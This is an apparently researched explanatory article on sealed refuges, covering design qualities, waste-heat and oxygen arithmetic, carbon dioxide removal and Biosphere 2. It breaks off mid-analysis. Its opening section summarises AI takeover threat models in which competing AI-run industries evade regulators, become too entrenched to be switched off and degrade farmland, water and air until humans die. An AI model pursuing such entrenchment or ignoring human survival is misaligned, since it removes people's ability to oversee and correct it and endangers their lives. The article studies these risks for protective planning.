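# Sealed habitats and off-world refuges as fallback protection for humans

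## What a sealed refuge is and why people might need one

A refuge, such as a Cold War fallout shelter, is a place built to keep some people alive through a disaster that kills people outside it. A sealed habitat is a living space that exchanges energy with its surroundings but almost no air, water or other matter. A sealed refuge is both, so its occupants get their air, water and food by recycling what is already inside. Writers on catastrophic risk have mostly proposed refuges for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Some researchers on artificial intelligence describe another threat that might require them, in which industry run by AI systems slowly makes the Earth's surface unfit for people.

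### The scenario

In this scenario many AI systems run companies or whole economies, and none of them controls the rest. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an online essay, describes one way this could unfold. Software that automates management spreads through industry because firms without it fall behind. The automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with each other, and manufacturers with robots can make almost anything the others order. Another program automates engineering, including work on the management software itself. Regulators lose track once the firms settle their accounts in their own digital currencies. People enjoy cheap goods for a long while. By the time they agree that the firms are working against human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life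 for anyone to switch them off. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen then run down, because the machines don't need them.

The essay retells the story twice, first with engineering automated before management and then with banks and regulators that keep up for longer, and the ending is the same both times. Competitive pressure to produce drives the process, whichever firm takes which step. This weakens the hope that a few well-meaning AIs will prevent the damage, because if one company stops, its rivals carry on and take its market.

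In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which people lose farmland to solar panels. Robots become the main producers and consumers. In region after region, covering a field with solar panels pays better than farming it, so food supplies shrink. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines rises in some places. Most of the remaining humans die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the end of farming, though the machines also kill some violent protesters. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility that people can work to avoid. An economics paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), similarly notes that a human economy and an AI economy on one finite planet may clash over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in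 space.

Some AIs in this world may be human-friendly, in that they want people to survive and will spend resources on it. The assumption here is that they hold only a minority of total power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect that. Countries that keep environmental protections may lose ground to countries without them, and a sudden industrial boom rewards whoever grabs newly valuable resources first. AIs would face the same selection, since one that leaves a river clean or a plain under wheat would grow more slowly. Human-friendly AIs could therefore be too weak to set rules for everyone else but still have enough resources to build and supply a shelter. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* remarks that even AIs with only a slight wish to spare people might boil the oceans yet keep some humans alive in a shelter.

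The likelihood of any of this is a matter of opinion. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a LessWrong post, gives a 35% chance that people die out after losing control of an early general-purpose AI, and a further 50% chance that they gradually cede the Earth to AI and die of pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three, with the last deaths before 2050. These are one person's judgements, not the output of a model. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a milder conclusion about AIs far more capable than people. If humans can flee from one such AI to its rivals, competition limits how much each AI takes, and an AI with no rivals still gains from keeping productive subjects alive. This argument depends on human output having value. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots have taken over nearly every task of economic value,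 so the AIs would lose nothing if people left or stopped working. A refuge is a fallback for people whose work no longer has value to the AIs.

### Forms and qualities of a refuge

The most modest form is a sealed enclave on Earth, underground, under water or in a closed structure on the damaged surface. It has normal gravity and nearby groundwater and raw materials, but the competing economies also have uses for Earth's land and minerals. An orbital habitat is away from the surface and can spin to imitate gravity, but it has no ground to dig, so all its air and shielding must come from elsewhere. A settlement on the Moon or Mars has rock for shielding and some local supplies. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that a fairly ordinary gas plant could replace the nitrogen a settlement loses with nitrogen from the thin Martian air, whereas the Moon has no atmosphere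 to draw on. Nobody knows whether children can grow up healthy in the weak gravity of either. If the AI economy did move into space, the off-world sites might well be in dispute and the enclave on Earth left alone.

What any of these should be like is the subject of Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. They list ten qualities:

- isolation, so that neither the catastrophe nor its aftermath reaches the people inside
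- secrecy, against outsiders who survive and come looking
- self-sufficiency
- a continuous population, because nobody can predict the date of the catastrophe
- accessibility for people who are not yet inside
- desirability, so that people want to live there
- pleasantness, so that they can stand it once they do
- monitoring of the outside world, which helps occupants decide when to leave
- a founder population large enough to repopulate the world
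- resources for rebuilding civilization, such as seeds, tools and libraries

They rank surface-independence above these and call it the "gold standard". A surface-independent refuge needs nothing from Earth's surface, and it may be underground, under water or in space. An underground farm that pipes in sunlight doesn't meet this standard, and neither do most of the places people usually think of as safe. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* acknowledges that islands meet it only in part, because ships and aircraft can still reach them. A much less isolated refuge is enough for some disasters. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), describes a case study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia were both successful refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither was physically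 sealed. Border controls can keep out a virus that travels with people, but they don't protect against failing farmland or poisoned air.

Baum and colleagues worry about the cost of space refuges and suggest adding them to missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce. That would save money but work against self-sufficiency. Turyshev points out that cheap deliveries from Earth make it easier to live off-world but weaken the incentive to manufacture anything there. He adds that a station relying on regular deliveries can do useful science or business without being a refuge from collapse on Earth. By that standard, the International Space Station is not a refuge, even though crews had occupied it continuously for 25 years by November 2025.

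### Refuges as safety barriers

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) draws on engineering to think about refuges. Some threats to humanity are unforeseen, so nobody can assign them probabilities or design against them one by one. Engineers have the same problem with complicated systems and use rules of thumb to deal with it. One is the safety factor, which means allowing only 50 tons, or 10, on a bridge that can carry 100. Humanity already has something like a safety factor in its numbers and its spread over most of the planet's land. Another is the safety barrier, a separate layer of protection that should be enough to prevent disaster by itself. A medieval castle had a moat, then walls, then defenders with boiling oil. The barriers have to be independent, so that the loss of one does not bring down the next, and as different from each other as possible.

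A safety factor can't protect people from a disaster that ruins the whole surface, because the damage reaches everywhere they live. The remaining protection is a barrier, and Jebari proposes an isolated, self-sufficient underground refuge. He wants it occupied at all times because a slow-acting microbe could otherwise come in with the first people to seek shelter. Crews would rotate every year or so, after quarantine.

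Jebari prefers digging to spaceflight because it is cheaper. Scaling up an estimate for a four-person Moon base gives about $700 billion for 80 colonists, plus $150 billion a year, and he suspects the true figure is two or three times higher. He compares the underground refuge to a missile submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion, and notes that even ten times as much would be a fraction of the Moon colony's price. Both estimates are rough, and the refuge, unlike a submarine, could not be built in a shipyard, but the gap is wide enough to allow for large errors. Jebari admits that an underground refuge lacks the Moon colony's distance from Earth. That distance matters more when the danger is an expanding industry than when it is fallout.

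Independence is hard to secure. A refuge that takes its electricity from the outside grid, or runs on the same software as the economy around it, can fail along with what it is supposed to back up. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables several refuges or backup systems at once. Turyshev lists shared software, command systems, pathogens and conflict among the things that could cause a settlement to fail together with Earth.

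A refuge also has to be finished before a catastrophe to save anyone. Jehn (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers to examine what makes places resilient, and argues that no location is safe against every kind of catastrophe and that warning will probably come too late to start building. Turyshev calculates the effect of delay using probabilities chosen for illustration. If there is a 1% chance over a century that Earth's population dies, and an off-world colony would outlive 90% of such events, then a colony that is ready now lowers the risk of total loss by 0.9 percentage points. One that takes 30 years to become independent lowers it by 0.63.

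### Waiting it out or staying for good

Jebari expects people to leave his refuge eventually. He wants it stocked with provisions for at least a few decades, and with solar cells, hydroponic equipment and manuals for restarting industry on the surface. Nearly all existing shelters are also meant for waiting out a passing disaster. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reports that Switzerland's communal bunkers hold four and a half months of food and that American nuclear submarines can stay under water for more than 90 days. He also doubts that refuges would help much against runaway AI or very long-term environmental damage. In the scenario of competing AI economies, people may never be able to leave, because the industry that ruined the surface is still there and still growing. The refuge would then have to be a permanent home.

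The difference between the two purposes comes down to a little bookkeeping, which needs three terms. Closure is the share of the material people consume that the habitat regenerates instead of drawing from stores or imports. It means nothing until one says which material, because a habitat can recycle nearly all its water and grow none of its food. A buffer is a usable reserve, such as air volume or stored water, that covers a shortfall until a failed process is working again. Endurance is how long the habitat lasts without imports, and for any one material Turyshev's formula for it is

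endurance = (usable stock − minimum stock) ÷ net daily loss

The minimum stock is the level below which the system stops working. The net daily loss is what recycling doesn't return, plus material that new residents tie up or that becomes unusable, minus local production.

A hypothetical habitat houses 100 people who each use 10 litres of water a day, or 1,000 litres in total. Its tank holds 60,000 litres, but 10,000 must stay in the system to keep it running, which leaves 50,000 to spare. If closure for water is 95%, the habitat loses 50 litres a day and the spare water lasts 1,000 days. If the recycler breaks down, the habitat loses the full 1,000 litres a day and the same water lasts 50 days. Those 50 days are the buffer, within which the crew must notice the fault, isolate it and finish the repair. The recycler also wears out a filter every 15 days. The store has 40 filters, of which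 the crew must always keep 4 in reserve, so the other 36 last 540 days. The habitat's endurance is therefore at most 540 days, because the first essential stock to run out sets the limit. Raising closure for water to 98% would make the water last 2,500 days but would not increase the habitat's endurance.

This formula is encouraging for a temporary disaster. Planners can estimate how long the disaster will last, work out which stock will run out first, and buy more of it. Losses are tolerable as long as supplies outlast the disaster. For permanent residence, a bigger store only postpones the end, so the net loss must fall to zero for every essential item, including filters, medicines, sensors and the machines that make the filters. Eliminating the net loss of one item still leaves the limits set by the others. Buffers also have to refill before each new breakdown.

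A ten-year crew can consist of healthy adults with the right training, but a permanent population has to bear and raise children, care for the old and train a replacement for each surgeon and reactor technician. Turyshev thinks that, with steady funding, both habitats that can recover from breakdowns and pilot plants for using local resources are credible within 10 to 20 years, but gives no date for a population that can carry on independently of Earth.

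### The 1,000-person habitat

Turyshev, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, describes a settlement of 1,000 residents in enough detail to test a permanent refuge part by part. It has 100,000 cubic metres of connected living space, 50 square metres of crops per person and about 30 tonnes of equipment per person, and its population grows by 1% a year. Much of his arithmetic assumes the settlement is on Mars. He wanted to see whether food, air, power, cooling and the replacement of worn-out equipment can all be provided for the same people at the same time, a question that studies of single technologies tend to leave open. He was writing about settlement in general, with deliveries from Earth that taper off as local production grows, and he does not consider AI economies that wreck Earth's surface. Nobody has built the habitat, many of its inputs are design choices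 rather than measurements, and Turyshev himself says that his examples do not calibrate a complete settlement.

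## How the surface could become unliveable and what a refuge must keep out

The 1,000 residents of Turyshev's habitat might need airtight walls or only good air conditioning, depending on what has gone wrong outside. Industry could overheat the surface, use up the oxygen, block the sunlight, pollute the air or dig up the ground. This damage could take anywhere from days to thousands of years.

### Waste heat

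Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace or a computer. Earth gets rid of heat only by radiating it to space, and a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If more heat comes in, the planet warms until the outgoing radiation matches it again:

new temperature = present temperature × (total heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼

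Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times the 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity uses. If energy use rose to 60 times its present level, the added heat would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight and raise Earth's absolute temperature by about 0.25%. That is a warming of 0.6 °C if calculated from the 255 kelvins at which Earth effectively radiates to space, or 0.7 °C if calculated from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins (15 °C). A thousandfold rise in energy use would add heat equal to 17% of absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by 10 to 11 °C.

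How much energy use warms the planet depends on the source. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel add all the heat they release, because it would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect heat that was arriving anyway, but they are dark and absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that perfectly black panels add heat equal to 30% of the power they collect. Covering the whole planet with them would still warm it by about 25 °C.

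These calculations ignore feedbacks, which dominate at a thousandfold. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps outgoing heat. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains that when the vapour gets thick enough, radiation escapes only from the upper atmosphere, which stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. The planet then can't emit more than roughly 300 watts per square metre, compared with the 239 it absorbs today. If it absorbs more than that limit, the surface keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated and the ground reaches about 1,400 kelvins.

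Goldblatt and Watson think that carbon dioxide alone is very unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse. Direct heat carries a greater risk of this because it adds to the energy coming in. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated from within by tides, counts internal heat in full towards a runaway limit of about 282 watts per square metre. A thousandfold rise in human energy use would bring Earth's total to 278 watts per square metre.

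The real threshold may be lower. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) strengthened the sunlight in a three-dimensional climate model. Once average sunlight passed 375 watts per square metre, up from 341 today, the model Earth never settled at a stable temperature. At today's reflectivity, the planet would absorb about 24 of those extra 34 watts, which is as much heat as industry would release at roughly 600 times present energy use. The comparison is loose because factories and sunlight deliver heat in different places. Even so, 10 °C looks like the low end of the warming that a thousandfold rise in energy use would cause.

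### How soon waste heat could matter

Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grows by 1% a year, habitable conditions on a planet end within about 1,000 years. They use two warming thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, according to earlier ecosystem simulations. Warming of about 42 °C could start to strip the planet of its water, although Leconte and colleagues found the upper atmosphere too cold and dry for much water to escape.

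That period starts with industrialization, around 1800, so more than two centuries have already passed. Energy use has grown at closer to 2% a year. Reaching the 6 °C threshold would require about a 500-fold increase from today's level, which would take roughly 620 years at 1% annual growth, 310 years at 2% and 41 years at 15%.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, base the 15% figure on the recent growth of AI's electricity demand. They calculate that if all energy use grew this fast, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years, at about 22,000 times present consumption. If Leconte and colleagues are right about the threshold, a runaway would begin after about 43 years. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and Nachtrieb and Smith expect it to match all other demand only around 2050, so the 67 years have not started.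 They also list things that could slow the growth, such as higher electricity prices and more efficient hardware.

Historical data also count against steady growth. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) reports that the data are statistically inconsistent with even a constant 1% a year. A calculation like Balbi and Lingam's is therefore better read as a warning about what growth would do than as a forecast. They point out that a civilization could stop growing, move its industry into space or shade its planet. Competing AI economies might do any of these, but a firm would have less incentive to pay for a sunshade because it would also cool its rivals' factories.

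### The claim of 6.5 years

A much shorter timeline appeared in 2026. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), Zhu and Zhu argue that heat will eventually limit AI, though AI might also reduce heat elsewhere, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. They don't quantify the limit until the sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026).

The calculation starts from an estimate that 0.3 °C of warming remains before the global total reaches 1.5 °C. Warming the climate system by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10^23 joules. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds up to 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. Dividing the energy needed by this yearly gain gives 6.5 years until warming reaches 1.5 °C.

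That division does not include AI. The energy imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, and all human energy use accounts for less than 3% of it. Zhu and Zhu suggest that unrestrained AI growth might cut the countdown to four or five years, but they don't calculate this. To cut it to five, AI would have to release an average of about 2 × 10^14 watts from now on, or ten times humanity's total energy use. Cutting it to four would take about twenty times humanity's total. In the radiation balance, an extra 1.36 watts per square metre produces only about 0.4 °C of warming before feedbacks. Passing 1.5 °C would do real harm, but it would not force people into sealed habitats.

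Their figure for heat capacity is still useful for showing how quickly temperature would respond to energy use. At a thousand times present consumption, industry would release enough heat to warm the climate system by 1.3 °C in the first year. Most of the 10 °C would arrive within about two decades. Boiling away the oceans would take at least 5,000 years at that power, but the surface would become unliveable for people long before then.

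### How much heat people can stand

People cool themselves by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Researchers therefore use the wet-bulb temperature to assess heat risk. It is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce at a given heat and humidity. For years the accepted theoretical limit of survival was six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, but laboratory studies have since found a lower limit.

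Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, put 12 volunteers in a climate chamber and raised the humidity in steps. Their core temperatures began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of about 32.3 °C. They then returned for two sessions of up to nine hours, one above that threshold and one below it. At a wet-bulb temperature of 33.7 °C, their core temperatures rose without levelling off, on course for heat stroke within ten hours. At 30.9 °C, the rise was slow enough that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. The wet-bulb temperature of 33.7 °C came from air at 42 °C and 57% humidity, and many volunteers could not finish that session, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*.

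Other chamber studies put the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30 to 31 °C. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review, attributes the difference from the theoretical 35 °C to clothing, movement and still air, all of which reduce evaporation. *How hot is too hot for people?*, another review, gives the example of a healthy young adult in a T-shirt and shorts, moving about gently indoors at 50% humidity with almost no breeze, who reaches the limit at an air temperature of 39.5 °C.

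No single wet-bulb temperature marks the limit of human survival everywhere. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* points out that in very hot, dry air, people can't sweat fast enough to use all the evaporation the air allows. The University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) used a model that includes this effect and found that six real heatwaves had already passed deadly limits. Their peak wet-bulb temperatures ranged from 24.3 °C in Phoenix to 30.9 °C in Larkana, Pakistan. The danger was greatest for older people in direct sun, and shade or cooling greatly reduced it.

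If the planet were 10 °C warmer, nobody could work outdoors in many places for much of the year. People could still live there in ordinary buildings with cooling and a dependable power supply, because the air would remain breathable. If the cooling broke down on the worst days, the occupants would have hours to fix it. Rock would protect an underground refuge for longer, although heat from the surface would slowly reach it.

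### Oxygen

The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10^18 kilograms of oxygen. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms a day, so eight billion people use 2.5 × 10^12 kilograms a year. With no plants to replace it, the supply would last about 500,000 years. If every plant on Earth died and rotted, the decay would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen.

Industry uses more oxygen. Burning fuel consumes about a kilogram of oxygen for every 13 million joules of heat released, and the world burns roughly 5.2 × 10^20 joules' worth of coal, oil and gas a year. That takes 4 × 10^13 kilograms of oxygen. At this rate the atmosphere's oxygen would last 30,000 years. Losing a quarter of it would take 7,500 years and leave sea-level air about as thin in oxygen as mountain air at 2,500 metres.

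Burning fuel a thousand times as fast would remove that quarter in seven or eight years, but the fuel would run out first. Nachtrieb and Smith's table of resources lists about 640,000 exajoules of remaining coal, oil and gas, and burning all of it would consume 4% of the oxygen. The carbon dioxide would be a more serious problem. If all of it stayed in the air, its concentration would approach 0.8%, above the 0.5% that workplace rules commonly allow over an eight-hour shift.

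*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a world in which the oxygen runs down. For that to happen, machines would need something else to combine it with, such as huge amounts of freshly exposed metal or rock, or a reason to extract it from the air and keep it. An industry that took 10^15 kilograms a year, about 500 times the weight of the world's annual steel output, would need 300 years to remove a quarter of the oxygen, so it would be among the last things people on the surface would lose.

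### Blocked sunlight

Smoke from burning cities or dust from an asteroid impact can dim the Sun for years. Solar panels block sunlight from one field at a time, which is how people lose their farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's story. In both cases people can still breathe outdoors, and hunger is the main danger.

A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could block sunlight from the whole Earth. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a design in which machines dismantle Mercury to build the collectors, and each batch powers the making of the next. Construction takes 31 years, but most of the collectors are built near the end, so sunlight on Earth would hardly change for the first 27 years and most of the loss would come in the last two or three. Photosynthesis would then stop. How cold Earth became would depend on the swarm's waste heat, some of which would reach the planet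 as infrared radiation.

Sparing Earth would mean giving up very little energy. At any moment, only about one collector in 70,000 would be between Earth and the Sun's disc, and turning those edge-on would let the light through. Human-friendly AIs with a small share of total power might be able to bargain for that. Without such a bargain, people would need heated shelters and crops grown under lamps.

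### Poisoned or contaminated air

Filters can remove smoke, radioactive dust and most airborne microbes. A high-grade fibre filter catches at least 99.97% of particles, even at the size that slips through most easily. Gases are harder to filter. Activated carbon adsorbs many of them, but it fills up and needs replacing, and it barely holds carbon monoxide. The safety of a refuge that draws in outside air therefore depends on how well its filters stop whatever chemical the machines release.

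Sealing greatly reduces the amount of outside air that needs cleaning. An ordinary ventilation system for 1,000 people, at 10 litres a second each, draws in 864,000 cubic metres a day. Turyshev's habitat has 100,000 cubic metres of living space. If its leak rate, the fraction of its air that it loses or exchanges with the outside, were 0.1% a day, 100 cubic metres would get in daily, nearly 9,000 times less.

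Even at this leak rate, a lasting poison would reach half its outside concentration indoors in about 1.9 years if nothing cleaned the air. If scrubbers cleaned all the habitat's air once a day, the indoor level would stay near 0.1% of the outdoor level. A sealed refuge on poisoned ground therefore needs both tight walls and a way to clean its air.

Microbes multiply, so a tiny leak can do as much harm as a large one. People also carry them in, so newcomers need quarantine, as in Jebari's plan.

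### Mining of the ground

Walls and filters can't protect a refuge if an AI economy mines the rock around it. The world now extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. At a thousand times that rate, lowering all the land on Earth by one kilometre would take about 4,000 years. But mining is concentrated where there is ore, so a refuge next to a rich deposit could be threatened within a few years while one in granite with no valuable ore was left alone for centuries. Nearby digging can also crack tunnels or drain the groundwater that a refuge depends on. The cheapest protection is to build where the ground has little value to anyone, though only leaving Earth would remove the risk completely.

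### Matching the protection to the damage

Oxygen loss is slow enough that people could prepare after it began. Waste heat would also leave decades to prepare, and anyone who can measure energy use could see the warming coming. But if energy use grows exponentially, most of the harm comes near the end. At 15% a year, a thousandfold increase takes 46 years, and the warming goes from 1 °C to 10 °C in the last 15. A collector swarm would also take decades to build, in plain view. Even with these slower threats, people could use the time only if they were still able to build. A new pathogen or a sudden toxic release might leave only days, so a refuge against either must already be closed and occupied.

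A fully sealed refuge on Earth protects against nearly every threat short of a runaway greenhouse or planet-scale mining, and even a badly damaged Earth may be easier to live on than Mars.

| Damage | Likely pace | Least protection that works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, dust or airborne microbes | Days to weeks | Filtered air, with quarantine for newcomers | Torn filters, or one infected arrival |
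| Warming of about 10 °C | Decades | Cooling | A power cut of several hours in the hottest places |
| Blocked sunlight | Weeks for smoke, decades for a collector swarm | Heating, with stored food or crops under lamps | Darkness that outlasts the food or power |
| Toxic gas that filters can't catch | Days to years | Full sealing | Leaks that outpace the scrubbers |
| Loss of oxygen | Centuries to thousands of years | Full sealing | Failure of the refuge's own oxygen supply |
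| Mining of the ground | Years near rich ore, far longer elsewhere | Another site, or leaving Earth if mining is everywhere | Demand for the new site |
| Runaway greenhouse | Decades, if energy use grows very fast | Leaving Earth | Dependence on supplies from Earth |

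## Keeping sealed air breathable and the lessons of Biosphere 2

People who seal themselves in a refuge to escape bad air outside use up the oxygen inside and add carbon dioxide. Each person uses 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day and breathes out about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide, so the 1,000 residents of Turyshev's habitat would use 307 tonnes of oxygen a year and produce 365 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Biosphere 2, a huge sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, oxygen ran low within 16 months for a reason the designers had not expected.

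### How fast the air goes bad

Engineers measure a gas in air by its partial pressure, which is its share of the total air pressure. At sea level the total is about 101 kilopascals, of which oxygen supplies 21 and carbon dioxide 0.04. Turyshev calculates that in 100,000 cubic metres of air, 1,000 people add 0.554 kilopascals of carbon dioxide a day and use up 0.640 kilopascals of oxygen. The two rates are similar, but the air starts with about 500 times as much oxygen as carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide therefore rises tenfold, to 0.4 kilopascals, in about 16 hours, while oxygen takes 4.7 days to fall by a seventh.

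NASA's limit for average carbon dioxide exposure over an hour is also 0.4 kilopascals. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency lowered the limit to this level in 2022, partly because astronauts had complained of headaches and lethargy when carbon dioxide was high. The evidence on how carbon dioxide affects thinking is less consistent. In one experiment, people made worse decisions when the concentration rose from 0.04% to 0.12%, but did as well at 0.25% as at 0.04%.

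If carbon dioxide removal stopped and nobody repaired it, the air in the habitat would change as follows:

| Time since the failure | Carbon dioxide (kilopascals) | Oxygen (kilopascals) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.4 | 20.6 | NASA's one-hour limit |
| 3.5 days | 2.0 | 18.7 | The peak on Apollo 13, when three astronauts shared a lander built for two |
| 4.7 days | 2.7 | 18.0 | Emergency level on the International Space Station |
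| 7.2 days | 4.1 | 16.4 | Dangerous to life |

By the end of that week, the residents would still have as much oxygen as people living 2,000 metres above sea level. Carbon dioxide would kill them long before they ran out of oxygen. These times assume that fans keep the air well mixed. Carbon dioxide would build up much faster in a closed bedroom with no ventilation.

### Removing carbon dioxide with machines

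The International Space Station removes carbon dioxide with zeolite, a mineral full of tiny pores. Air first passes through a drying bed, because moisture would fill the pores, and then through the zeolite, which holds the carbon dioxide. When the zeolite is nearly full, valves send the air through a second pair of beds. Heaters and a vacuum then drive the carbon dioxide out of the first pair so that those beds can be used again. The main weakness is that the zeolite beads slowly crumble into dust that clogs the bed. Newer systems use amines, compounds that release carbon dioxide below 70 °C, whereas zeolite needs more than 200 °C.

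For the station, O'Sullivan and colleagues give a design target of 181 kilograms and 1 kilowatt for a machine that serves four people. Turyshev's habitat would need about 240 of these machines, with a total mass of 44 tonnes and a power demand of 240 kilowatts. That power demand is well within the 1.5 megawatts he sets aside for processing gas and water, and one large plant would probably work better than hundreds of small ones.

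For emergencies, the station keeps canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide and needs hardly any equipment. Each kilogram absorbs at most 0.92 kilograms of carbon dioxide and then has to be thrown away. A habitat of 1,000 people would use at least 1.1 tonnes of lithium hydroxide a day, so a 33-tonne supply would last at most a month while repairs were made.

Removing carbon dioxide does not by itself recover the oxygen in it. The space station now vents the gas overboard. It used to run a Sabatier reactor, which combines carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make methane and water:

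CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

An electric current then splits the water into oxygen, which the crew breathes, and hydrogen, which goes back to the reactor. But half the hydrogen leaves in the methane, so the station could recycle only about half of its carbon dioxide. The reactor shut down for good after contamination ruined its catalyst. The Bosch process makes solid carbon instead of methane and could in theory recover all the oxygen, but it is harder to run because the carbon builds up inside the reactor. For 1,000 people it would produce 273 kilograms of carbon a day. That carbon came from their food, and a habitat that grows its own food needs it back, so most of the carbon dioxide should eventually go to the crops.

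### Why plants alone are a risky control

Plants build sugars from carbon dioxide and water and release oxygen. People and microbes do the reverse when they break the sugars down. If a farm grew everything the residents ate, and all the waste then rotted or burned, the oxygen produced would match the oxygen consumed over time.

The crops' uptake of carbon dioxide would not match the residents' output from hour to hour, because plants give off carbon dioxide in the dark. A dead crop absorbs none and releases more as it rots. Replacing it takes months, but the residents have only 16 hours before carbon dioxide exceeds NASA's limit. Turyshev therefore wants backup machines that can support everyone without any plants, supplying 35 kilograms of oxygen and removing 42 kilograms of carbon dioxide an hour. The machines need their own air ducts, and power and cooling that would survive whatever killed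 the crops.

The oxygen reserve needed is a manageable size. If the whole farm died and took 120 days to regrow, the residents would breathe 101 tonnes of oxygen in the meantime, which would fit as a liquid in a tank of about 90 cubic metres.

### How Biosphere 2 was built and sealed

Space Biospheres Ventures built Biosphere 2 near the town of Oracle with money from the Texan heir Ed Bass. The project cost about $200 million. Its inventor, John Allen, and his team hoped to learn how to make small self-contained ecosystems that people could take to the Moon and Mars.

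The building covered 1.27 hectares and held about 200,000 cubic metres of air. It contained a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, a small ocean with a coral reef, a farm and living quarters for eight people. Sunlight came through the glass. An energy centre outside supplied electricity and piped in hot and cold water for heating and cooling. Each resident had 25,000 cubic metres of air, 250 times as much as in the living space of Turyshev's habitat.

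William Dempster, who designed the sealing system, had to allow for air expanding as it warms. If the temperature in a rigid building rises by 10 °C, the air pushes outward with a force equal to the weight of about 350 kilograms on every square metre of glass, and the building leaks through every crack or bursts. Dempster (2008) explains in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* that Biosphere 2 had two chambers called lungs, which swelled and shrank with the air inside. They kept the pressure difference with the outside below 8 pascals, less than a ten-thousandth of normal air pressure. The builders lined the ground with welded stainless steel and even sealed the gaps between the strands inside electric cables, because air can creep along them.

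Dempster's team measured the leak rate in two ways. First, they raised the inside pressure to 125 pascals and watched for weeks as the lungs deflated. They calculated the leakage at normal pressure from the rule that flow through a small hole varies with the square root of the pressure. Second, they released harmless tracer gases and measured how fast outside air diluted them. Both methods gave a leak rate below 10% a year. All the flaws in 80 kilometres of caulked joints and 16 kilometres of welds were equivalent to a single hole 19 millimetres wide.

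At that leak rate, a lasting poison outside would take about seven years to reach half its outdoor concentration inside, even if nothing cleaned the air. A refuge on Earth could copy the lungs, but they would not help against leaks in orbit, where the full pressure of the air inside pushes outward on every seal.

### Where the oxygen went

When the first crew entered Biosphere 2 on 26 September 1991, the air was 20.9% oxygen, as it is outdoors, but the level soon began to fall by about 0.014 percentage points a day. After nearly a year it was down to 16%, equivalent to the air at 3,300 metres. By mid-January 1993, 475 days after closure, it was 14.4%. Crew members felt as if they were living at 14,000 feet (about 4,300 metres), according to The New York Times (2019). The managers finally sent in a truckload of liquid oxygen, and the crew ran around with joy as the gas entered the building.

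A leak could not have caused the fall in oxygen, because the air outside had more oxygen than the air inside. Even with no plants to replace the oxygen they used, the eight crew members' breathing would have lowered the level by less than 0.003 percentage points a day, only about a fifth of the actual loss.

Soil microbes seemed the obvious cause of the falling oxygen. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) estimates that the soil contained 540 tonnes of organic carbon. The builders had laid the soil up to five metres deep so that the ecosystems could mature over many decades. Microbes use oxygen when they consume this carbon. Consuming all of it would have used up the building's oxygen more than 20 times over, so the microbes needed to consume only about 1% to cause the whole decline.

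But microbes give off roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use, so a fall of 6.5 percentage points in oxygen should have raised carbon dioxide by a similar amount, to a lethal level. Instead, carbon dioxide averaged about 0.25% in the dark December of 1991 and 0.11% the following June.

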